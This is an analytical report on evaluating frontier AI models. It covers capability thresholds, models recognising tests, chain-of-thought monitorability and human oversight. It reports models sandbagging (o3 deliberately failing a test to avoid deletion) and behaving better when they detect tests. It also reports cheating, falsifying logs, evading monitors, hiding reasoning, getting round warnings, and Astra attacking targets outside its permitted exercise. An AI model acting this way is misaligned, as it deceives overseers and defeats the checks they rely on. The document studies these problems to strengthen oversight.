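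Anthropic made the same judgement about Mythos 5.2 in November, though the evidence was mixed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card as saying that no report expert teams produced with the model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Yet 13 of the 16 participants in one exercise thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have put it above. This is a serious gap, because a developer that does not set that score in advance can keep finding that each slightly better model still falls just below the threshold.

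Anthropic's test for influence campaigns had the opposite problem. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range the company associates with a danger threshold. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because models had reached the top of the test and the people they had to influence were simulated. That may be right, since a model that persuades simulated people might not persuade real ones, and this is the kind of false positive that the formula above leaves out. But if the test is a doubtful proxy for real influence, failing it would also have been poor evidence that the model lacked the ability.

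For research on AI itself, only a narrow claim of inability remains. METR (2026) thinks it unlikely, though it is uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic's own threshold is lower than full automation. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as met when AI progress runs at twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said that it may meet this threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Even if the models cannot entirely replace human researchers, they may already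 have made research dangerously fast.

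## Whether systems behave the same when tested and when used

As developers become less able to argue that their models cannot do dangerous things, they rely more on evidence that the models tend not to do them. Most of that evidence comes from propensity tests, and relying on these tests means assuming that a model behaves the same in use as in the test. But many models can now recognise when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and some behave differently when they do.

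### How awareness distorts a test

Evaluators might put a coding agent to work at an invented company and plant a file of passwords where the agent will find it. If the agent leaves the file alone, it might do the same in any job, or it might have held back only because the scene looked staged. The test result is the same in both cases, but in the second it is no evidence of how the agent would behave at a real company.

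The worry in capability tests is sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers, then submitted answers that earned a failing score.

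The note gave o3 a reason to fail, and most capability tests contain nothing like it. A model can sandbag only if it recognises the test, has some reason to do badly, and hides its ability convincingly. It can pass a propensity test just by behaving well for a while, which training rewards anyway, so propensity tests are more vulnerable to models behaving differently when tested.

How far a test misleads depends on two things. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model takes the situation for a test, m_a its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and m_u its rate in the others. The evaluators observe

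m = a × m_a + (1 − a) × m_u.

If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, its rate there is close to m_u, and evaluators underestimate it by a × (m_u − m_a). With invented figures of 80% for a, 1% for m_a and 10% for m_u, they observe 2.8% when the rate in use is 10%. If m_a and m_u are equal, the error is zero even for a model that recognises every test. So evaluators need to know both how often a model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does, but they have far more data on how often it recognises them.

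### How often models recognise a test

In one of the first large studies, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, collected from 61 datasets, came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for people.

UK AISI examined the same ability in Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in early 2026. According to O'Brien, who cites Anthropic's system card, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Apollo Research also had early access. The model's written reasoning showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment (whether its aims match its developers' intentions) without substantial further experiments.

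Anthropic now also looks for evaluation awareness inside its models. In its automated audits, an investigator model with tools for reading internal states reads each transcript, and a judge model scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness appears to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

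In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening. The highest figure comes from a UK AISI pre-release test in which Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

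These percentages do not form a single trend. A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, so 96% is an upper limit on how often Mythos 5.2 recognized that test as a test. The 43% is a stricter measure, but it relies on one model to interpret another's internal states.

The research lab Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can tell when someone is evaluating them (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*).

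Models can learn to recognize alignment tests without being trained on them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examines a stage of o3's training that aimed only to make the model more capable. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though none of the training used alignment tests. OpenAI suggests that reasoning about how work will be graded or checked, which it calls metagaming, helps models earn reward in almost any training task. If so, models will probably keep getting more aware of tests as long as developers train them this way.

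### When a model stops mentioning the test

The easiest way to measure awareness of testing is to count how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought. This rate is the share of runs in which the model is aware, multiplied by the chance that it says so when it is aware. The rate can therefore fall because the model is aware less often, which would be good news, or because it says so less often when it is aware.

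Opus 4.6 shows the difficulty. O'Brien reports that in UK AISI's testing, it disclosed awareness of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for its predecessor. If the two models were equally likely to mention such awareness when they had it, awareness would have dropped by about four fifths. Yet the newer model was better at identifying tests when asked. It may still have thought about tests less often when not asked, but the more natural reading is that it had become less likely to mention its awareness.

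OpenAI had the same problem with o3. In one test, a model under pressure can falsify a log to hide readings above a permitted limit. Metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it cannot yet tell whether the model learned to record the readings honestly for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. In a different test, which gives the model a reason to sandbag, both rates rose over the same period.

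Measuring a model's internals can help detect awareness of being tested that the model doesn't state. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5% and stated awareness at 0.8%, so someone reading only the model's reasoning would have missed most of it.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

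Apollo and OpenAI edited o3's reasoning to test directly whether awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

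Apollo argues from results like these that evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and that it materially affects every test by someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* similarly argues that unless evaluators do something to counter awareness, their conclusions are not valid.

The evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' choices in tests with similar choices in real use, on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. Correct and incorrect statements of the purpose moved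 success rates in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

Awareness of being tested can make a model's behaviour look worse, although it is usually assumed only to make it look better. If an agent wrongly decides that a test rewards persistence, it may push past a warning that it would respect in real work. Misbehaviour in a propensity test therefore does not prove that the model misbehaves as often in use, whereas success in a capability test does prove that the model has at least that much ability.

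The effect can also change quickly between models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports results from a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added one line to say that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Fable 5.1's rate of cheating fell only from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%.

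peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers a single task, chosen because changes to it had been revealing before. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark was for, so the result fits Hsu and Arnesen's explanation as well as Apollo's. Still, another of peralice's findings points the same way. Fable 5.2 cheated much less than other models on a set of tasks built as traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had real flaws. Overall it seemed to lie and exploit weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. What had changed was mainly how it behaved when the trap was recognisable.

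So neither position holds for every model and every test. A clean record on obvious traps is now weak evidence about Fable 5.2, and Apollo was probably right to expect little from its usual tests of Opus 4.6. But the data don't support applying Apollo's rule to every test done without access to a model's internals. Fable 5.1 behaved much the same with and without the added line, and even o3 misbehaved in 18.6% of runs with test-aware reasoning inserted, so its tests still revealed a problem. UK AISI names awareness as a limit on its sabotage tests, but it still found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

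Small average effects offer limited reassurance because alignment tests are meant to detect rare and serious behaviour. A model could act the same in almost every test and differ only in the few where misbehaviour would be disastrous. Developers could settle part of the question by publishing the effect of test awareness for each new model. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives the 43% but little information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. In terms of the earlier formula, Anthropic has reported something close to a but not the difference between m_u and m_a, and correcting the test results requires both.

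Until someone measures the difference between how systems behave in tests and in use, good test results could mean either that a model is better behaved or that it recognised the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic already disagree about whether newer models behaved better in one set of staged tests because of improved training or because they recognised the tests.

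### More realistic tests

The obvious remedy is to make tests look more like real work, since many are easy to spot. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests. It labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests and 5.38% of those from real ChatGPT traffic. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on clear clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

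Evaluators can remove clues like those, but this works only if they know which clues matter and the next model doesn't pick up on others. It is also harder when the stakes are higher. A real assistant seldom gets a chance to disable its own monitoring, so a test that offers one looks suspicious however carefully it is written. Developers can also keep descriptions of tests out of the training data. That should help with models that recognise a particular test, but it would help less with awareness like o3's, which arose from ordinary training.

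### Simulating a release

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI test a new model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. They take conversations that users had with the current model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The new model then writes the next reply. A grader model checks these replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind is used to forecast how often it will happen after release. Once the model is released, OpenAI runs the same check on real traffic and compares the results with the forecast.

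GPT-5.2 gave few signs of awareness in these simulations:

| Setting | Identified as a test when asked | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated release | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (cheating to score well) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

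The forecasts were useful but uneven. The researchers tried the method on several releases in the GPT-5 series. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In 13 of these cases, the researchers could compare the simulation with OpenAI's standard tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. The simulation was right in 12 of them and the standard tests in 7.

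For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the simulation's predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. They compared these with a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds but no more accurate on average. It did better when behaviour changed, coming closer in 8 of the 11 cases where GPT-5.4's rate differed from the previous model's by a factor of at least 1.5.

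The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error seems to have come from technical differences between the simulation and the real product. If the two had matched, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

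Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because they read files and call services whose contents have changed since the original conversation. The researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had little information, a judge comparing a real and a simulated run mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it was given the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to live services, the figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give.

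Instead of assuming that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use, the method relies on several other assumptions. One is that people will use the new model much as they used the old one, which is doubtful when the new model can do things nobody would have asked of the old one. Another is that the grader can recognise misbehaviour, and for deception it often relies on the model's written reasoning.

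The misbehaviour must also be common enough to show up in the simulation. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. If users then had 100 million conversations with the model, about ten would end in that failure. Staged tests can put a model in rare situations on purpose, so simulation cannot replace them for the gravest risks.

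Outsiders also lack access to the developer's conversations with users, so the researchers tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough for a rough independent check on a chatbot, but nobody has shown that the approach works for agents.

### Access to a model's internals

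For staged tests, Apollo proposes letting outside evaluators look inside the model, known as white-box access. Apollo wants them to have at least the raw chain of thought, the ability to fine-tune the model, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's activations, which are the internal values it computes while producing an answer. With activations, evaluators can look for awareness of being tested that the model never puts into words. If a developer can suppress the internal signal of this awareness during its own tests, Apollo argues that outside evaluators should be able to do the same, so that they can compare the model's behaviour with and without the signal.

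Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from this access, but the argument is sound. To measure m_u, evaluators have to observe the model when it does not suspect a test. If a model suspects nearly every test, suppressing that suspicion may be the only way to do this. The experiment on o3 was possible only because OpenAI let Apollo edit the model's reasoning. Under the EU's Code of Practice, adequate access for a company's own evaluators already includes activations where appropriate.

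White-box methods have assumptions of their own. A tool for reading activations may recognise only some forms of awareness of being tested, in which case suppressing those forms leaves the others in place and the test still overstates how well the model behaves. Suppression may also cause extra misbehaviour by disturbing other parts of the model rather than by removing awareness. Evaluators can check for this by suppressing unrelated signals to the same degree and seeing whether behaviour changes as much.

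A developer could also make the tools less reliable by training with them. OpenAI warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a tool detects metagaming, the model may learn to avoid detection and continue metagaming. The tools are therefore more trustworthy when developers keep them out of training, which an outsider can confirm only by seeing the training process as well as the finished model. Apollo has begun to seek this kind of access. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the developer and test its safety claims there, and Apollo has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

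## Whether a system's written reasoning shows what it is doing

Few overseers can look at a model's activations, but many already read its chain of thought. It is mostly in ordinary language, and a second model can check it in bulk. It can also show what a model was trying to do, which is often unclear from its actions. Suppose an agent doing safety research reports that a promising method failed. The method may not work, the agent may have made a mistake, or it may have sabotaged the experiment. The agent's commands could look much the same in all three cases.

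*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this access to a model's intentions as a unique opportunity for AI safety. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and UK AISI. They recommend chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other methods, because it misses some misbehaviour, and warn that it may be fragile.

### What has to be true of the text

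Monitoring the chain of thought works only if a model has to write down its hard thinking. A model usually computes each token using a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it writes something. For a longer calculation, it writes an intermediate result and reads it back, much as people do long division on paper. Misbehaviour that takes little thought may not appear in the written reasoning at all.

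Monitoring a system's written reasoning also assumes that the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model might choose an answer because the user seems to favour it, then write a respectable argument from the evidence. A monitor would find nothing wrong with the argument.

The model must also not shape the text for its readers. Training can teach it to do this, because penalties for writing about cheating, like those for metagaming, may lead it to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI therefore aims to avoid strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought. It has also argued that training makes the chain of thought a private space where a model can think anything without being punished. That argument gets weaker as models learn that monitors read the text, as Gemini 4 Argon evidently had.

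### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The property may be a kind of misbehaviour, or something harmless such as whether the agent used a hint. The agent does a task, a second model reads some or all of the record and answers a question about it, and the researchers compare the answer with what they know to be true. They built 13 evaluations, with 24 environments in total, of three types:

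- **Intervention.** The researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor must tell whether the change influenced the agent's answer.
- **Process.** The task has only a few valid solutions, like a maths problem that requires one of certain theorems. The monitor must tell which steps the agent took.
- **Outcome-property.** The researchers can check some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The monitor must predict it.

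The accompanying paper, Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, introduces a new score for these tests. OpenAI calls it g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is their product:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears cases that don't. The score is the product of the two, so a monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags at random can't score above 0.25. Simple accuracy would be a worse measure, because if only 1% of runs contain cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

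A high score doesn't guarantee a usable monitor, though. Suppose 60 of 100,000 sessions contain serious misbehaviour, and a monitor has a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 99%. Its score is 0.89. It catches 54 of the 60, but it also flags about 1,000 harmless sessions, so someone has to review about 20 flags for each real case it catches.

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Longer reasoning was also easier to monitor, which fits the idea that models write things down when they need to. But a developer can save money and time by making its model reason more briefly, which gives monitors less to read. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that commercial as well as technical pressures could remove this way of seeing a model's reasoning.

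OpenAI found that developers can recover some monitorability by replacing a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model can perform roughly as well, but it uses more computing and may be slightly less capable, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Asking the agent follow-up questions also helped, though most of the benefit came from its written reasoning about the question rather than its answers to the user.

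Even then, monitors did very badly on a test of whether a model was trying to please the user. OpenAI also examined two large reinforcement learning runs and found no meaningful harm to monitorability, but warned that much larger runs might harm it. These tests have the same limit as those in the previous section: a model that recognises it is being tested may reason differently in real use.

### The GPT-6 Astra case

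Less than nine months later, OpenAI released Astra, the model it had just classified as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. It also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of maths problems solved without written reasoning, in minutes of human work (UK AISI) | 3.6 | 30.9 |
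| Followed an instruction about its reasoning text, when that text was 750 to 1,250 tokens long | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Unwanted outcomes in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

Press coverage around its launch said that Astra uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more of its reasoning outside the text. A model with recurrent depth runs its internal values through some of the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Because it can do more steps between tokens, it needs to write fewer steps down. Astra apparently uses only a little recurrent depth.

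Whether this explains the drop is disputed. OpenAI is "quite confident" that no change of architecture accounts for Astra's greater control over its reasoning text, and one of its researchers has said the same about the overall drop in monitorability. The company is also fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training. Yet Astra's control over the text rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and OpenAI was still investigating why. The rise coincided with a growing ability to work without written reasoning. If greater general ability caused both, other developers should expect the same problem whatever design they choose, but if recurrent depth contributed more than OpenAI thinks, they could avoid some of the problem by not using it. Outsiders cannot settle this without access to the training runs.

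#### What the monitors lost

OpenAI compared monitors that read only the reasoning, monitors that saw only the actions, and monitors that saw both. With Astra, scores fell at most lengths of reasoning for monitors that read only the reasoning, and generally fell for monitors that saw both. Scores rose for monitors that saw only the actions.

Most of the loss came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence a monitor needed. More of them were also empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap between the models mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

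In other cases, the written reasoning did not show what the system was doing. One set of health questions included a patient's opinion, which shifted Astra's answers. Even when Astra's reasoning was long, it gave what looked like a justification independent of that opinion. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, which is one reason the action-only monitors improved. Longer reasoning would not have fixed the mismatch between Astra's text and its computation.

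Users, and sometimes testers, see summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the raw text. When UK AISI tested it on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. UK AISI also found that Astra reasons in a compressed style with more unclear phrases, though most of the text remained understandable.

In tests, recent models have evaded monitors more often than earlier ones, usually because researchers told them to, but in at least one case because the model knew a monitor was present. OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch Astra underperforming on purpose. This weakens any claim that the model can't do something if the evidence that it tried is its own written reasoning.

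#### Whether Astra really behaves better

OpenAI justified the release by arguing that the model's own good behaviour matters most and that monitoring is an additional layer. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. But a less informative chain of thought can make a model look safer than it is.

The coding simulation has this weakness because its monitor judged each run by reading the chain of thought. The monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, but those counts depend on how often it detects misbehaviour as well as how often the model misbehaves. If it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour, it would have to have caught only 42% of Astra's (0.9 × 34/73) for the two models to have misbehaved equally often. A drop that large seems unlikely because many serious violations are visible in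 a model's actions, but a smaller drop could explain part of the difference in flags.

The office simulation is better evidence because it measures what happened, such as unauthorised purchases and leaked data. The rate of unwanted outcomes there fell by more than four fifths. With the default instructions about when to ask the user for approval, it was 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. In another test, Sol tried to get round a warning or restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. A change in the reasoning text can't plausibly explain differences this large, so Astra probably does behave better than Sol in ordinary work.

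UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. In a subset of runs chosen because such attacks were more likely, its chain of thought always included reasoning about what it was allowed to do, and it often went ahead anyway. The chain of thought was therefore informative, at least in these runs. Astra also often reasoned that the exercise might be simulated, so UK AISI is unsure how far the result applies to real systems.

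#### The added safeguards

OpenAI responded mainly with more monitoring. The internal monitoring it had begun in August now alerts staff who can stop the work. OpenAI also tests a model's alignment before allowing internal use. Gizmodo reports that, before the launch, the company had promised additional chain-of-thought monitoring for the public product.

The public version of the monitor reads Astra's reasoning together with its actions and the conversation, and it can pause or end a session that looks seriously wrong. It runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step, so harm can occur before it reacts. Its coverage also varies by product. Some requests through OpenAI's API aren't linked to one another, so the monitor can check each request but can't follow or pause the whole session.

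Letting the monitor see actions makes sense, since that is where Astra became easier to read. But adding monitors that rely partly on the chain of thought does not replace the information now missing from it. OpenAI acknowledges this and is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read activations. It also says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned. The system card does not give the limit, so outsiders will not be able to tell when a later model crosses it.

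### UK AISI's December findings

In May, UK AISI warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode. By December, some of that erosion had happened faster than Taylor and colleagues expected.

The clearest change is that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. UK AISI tests this with competition mathematics and measures a problem's difficulty by how long a strong student would need. According to 凤凰网科技, Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had reached about 6 minutes. These times are estimates for people, and the model itself answers at once. UK AISI's September figure, from brief testing before Astra's release, was 30.9 minutes, the difficulty at which the model succeeded half the time.

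UK AISI cautioned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. That probably doesn't fully explain the result, because *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reached a similar figure with 37 benchmarks that go well beyond mathematics. The same researchers' median forecast, from data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028. They had expected 30 minutes by the end of the decade, and Astra got there about three years early.

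Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI tested models only under explicit instruction and has no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI to Google DeepMind, which accepts that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. However, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records or weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning remained transparent. METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with the reasoning itself.

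### Is this kind of monitoring ending?

Some critics expect chain-of-thought monitoring to stop working within a year. OpenAI warns that if later models lose monitorability at a similar rate, it will soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. UK AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves, but judges that monitoring remains useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

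The best evidence for UK AISI's view comes from an OpenAI test. Researchers gave Astra a programming job and told it to secretly solve an unrelated maths problem while doing it. They chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to the full record detected the secret work every time. OpenAI concludes that Astra probably cannot hide complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and that the main risk is therefore misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning.

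That conclusion is slightly too optimistic. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming job. A harmful project can require a lot of reasoning that mostly looks harmless, just as most of an embezzler's bookkeeping looks ordinary. Long reasoning gives a monitor more chances to notice something, but it helps only if some of the necessary steps look wrong when written down.

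The 40-minute figure is also easy to misread in the other direction, because competition problems are short and self-contained. An agent that wants to break into a network has to explore it, react to what it finds and keep track of the results for hours or days. It is unlikely to do all of that without writing its reasoning down, and many of the steps would show in its actions. The figure is more worrying for decisions that take a person a few minutes, such as whether to hold back on a test or leave a flaw out of a report. Actions also reveal least in these cases, because deliberate failure looks like ordinary failure.

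The claim that monitoring written reasoning is ending as a safeguard is roughly right for misbehaviour that takes little thought, but premature for long projects. A plan to cheat found in the reasoning is still strong evidence, but finding nothing is much less informative than it was a year ago, especially if the reasoning is short. It is hard to predict from one large jump in one model how quickly monitoring will lose its remaining value. Another jump of the same proportion would raise the figure from 40 minutes to about four and a half hours.

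Developers have some influence over whether a system's written reasoning shows what it is doing. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that advances in capability must not reduce the ability to scrutinise AI. A developer that agreed could turn down designs that move reasoning out of the text, or accept the monitorability tax by running a smaller model for longer. OpenAI has taken one modest step of this kind, since it has no current plans to let customers run Astra with its reasoning switched off. The larger steps would raise costs or reduce performance, so a competitor that skipped them would have a cheaper or more capable product.

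## Whether human and AI reviewers can recognise bad behaviour

A reviewer can have a complete record of what a system did and still miss the problem. If a coding agent writes a billing program that ignores refunds, a reviewer who reads all the code will still miss the mistake unless they think about refunds. Any review, whether by a person or another AI model, depends on the reviewer's ability to tell good work from bad.

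### Human oversight in EU law

The EU AI Act relies on people's ability to recognise bad behaviour in high-risk AI systems. It classes systems as high-risk mostly because of their use, such as screening job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

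*Article 14* will not apply until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and biometric identification, and until August 2, 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

The article gives overseers information and powers, but a person can know about automation bias and still give in to it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece, similarly argues that a law can guarantee that someone can intervene, but not that they can still recognise when to. It adds that regulators already reject token human review under the EU's data protection law. The reviewer of an automated decision needs both the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to judge it.

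For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If each reviewer wrongly confirms half of all false matches and their mistakes are independent, a quarter of the false matches get through. But two people looking at the same blurry photo, with the same suggestion from the system, will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the share would be between a quarter and a half.

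### How often people catch a system's mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the supplied checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

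Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking of their own before accepting the code, but often it was the wrong kind, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to review its own work. In the task with the billing program that ignored refunds, entering a charge and an equal refund exposes the fault at once because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge does not. In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the result meant.

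Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. The effect of seeing an obvious failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after one, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from six people. If this result holds up, an agent that is nearly always right will be especially hard to supervise, because its reviewers will rarely see the failures that would keep them alert.

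The 39% is not a general rate. Success varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, the defects were planted, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the stakes felt low. Skill helped, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of their silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. But according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

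*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews more evidence from medicine. In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Real products make far fewer errors, and no patient's health was at stake in the experiment. It isn't obvious which way these differences bias the result, since frequent errors might have made the radiologists more suspicious than they would be at work.

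People also look less carefully when a system raises no alarm. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually large share of cases the AI got wrong, but the result matters for any arrangement in which people look closely only at what a monitor flags.

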